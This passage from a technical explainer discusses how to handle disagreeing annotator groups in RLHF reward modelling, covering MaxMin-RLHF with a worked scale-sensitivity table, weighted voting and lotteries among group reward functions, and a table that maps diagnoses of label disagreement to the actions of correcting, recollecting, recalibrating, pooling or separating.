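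Letting users choose a reward function avoids having to guess which one they prefer. A setting for short or long answers is easy to understand and affects only the person who chooses it. For contested values, however, Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalization can reinforce biases and create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small number of functions. A user's choice also doesn't justify an answer that could harm a third party.

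A developer who must offer one model to everybody can aim to help the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big],$$

the lowest average reward that any group receives, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the example below, responses A and B each please one group, and this objective selects the compromise C.

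| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lower score | Group 2 plus 3 | Lower score now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −2 | 1 | **1** |
| B | −2 | 2 | −2 | 5 | −2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** | 3.5 | 0.5 |

As the last two columns show, adding 3 to all of group 2's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but changes which response the objective selects. Group 1 now has the lower score under both B and C, so the objective selects A, group 1's favorite. Developers therefore have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, which the preference labels don't determine. The objective also ignores group size, so a group of two people has as much influence as a group of two thousand. On a factual question, it may reject a correct answer to satisfy people who are wrong.

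The system can instead choose answers by a vote among the reward functions, each weighted by the size of its group. With two groups, the larger one then wins every contested comparison, so having separate functions doesn't help the minority. Halpern and colleagues suggest a lottery, in which the system picks a function at random, in proportion to its weight, each time it answers. With groups of 90 and 10 percent, the minority's preferred answer appears 10 percent of the time, but mostly to members of the majority. Users would get the answer their own group prefers 82 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent if the majority always won.

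They also suggest that the system show several answers side by side. This suits advice on questions with more than one reasonable answer. But it makes replies longer, and on a factual question it can make an error look like a legitimate alternative.

### From diagnosis to action

Separate reward functions make sense when the same groups reappear on new items, each side can reasonably be given what it prefers on the disputed issue, and each group's own function predicts its choices better than the pooled one does. Even then, it is usually better to share features between the groups and separate only the weights that differ.

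| Diagnosis | Deciding evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped columns or a reversed scale | The annotator consistently fails control items, or agreement changes sign in one batch | **Correct** the labels |
| Opposed answers on a matter of fact | An outside source or a qualified expert settles the question | **Correct** the wrong labels, then pool |
| Habit of choosing one side of the screen | Choices follow position when the order changes | **Recollect** with a separate random order for each annotator |
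| Different readings of the task | Annotators describe different questions | **Recollect** with clearer or separate questions |
| Careless or unstable answers | Repeated labels match only about as often as chance predicts | **Recollect** from other annotators |
| Too little data, or no annotator codes | The interval includes zero, or nobody can tell who sided with whom | **Recollect** with codes and shared pairs; until then, an ensemble fitted to vote shares can preserve the split |
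| Same ranking, different use of the scale | Scores disagree but choices agree, and slopes are positive | **Recalibrate** each rater |
| Random error around shared preferences | No grouping survives on new items | **Pool** |
| Real groups, but no gain from separate functions | The pooled model predicts each group as well as the group's own model does | **Pool**, and keep the annotator codes for a later test |
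| Stable opposition on one style or value | Agreement between groups is negative on new items of that kind, and separate functions improve predictions for the minority | **Separate** the rewards for that kind of item and share the rest |
| Stable opposition on nearly everything | Agreement between groups is negative on most kinds of item, and control items rule out a reversed scale | **Separate** the reward functions entirely |
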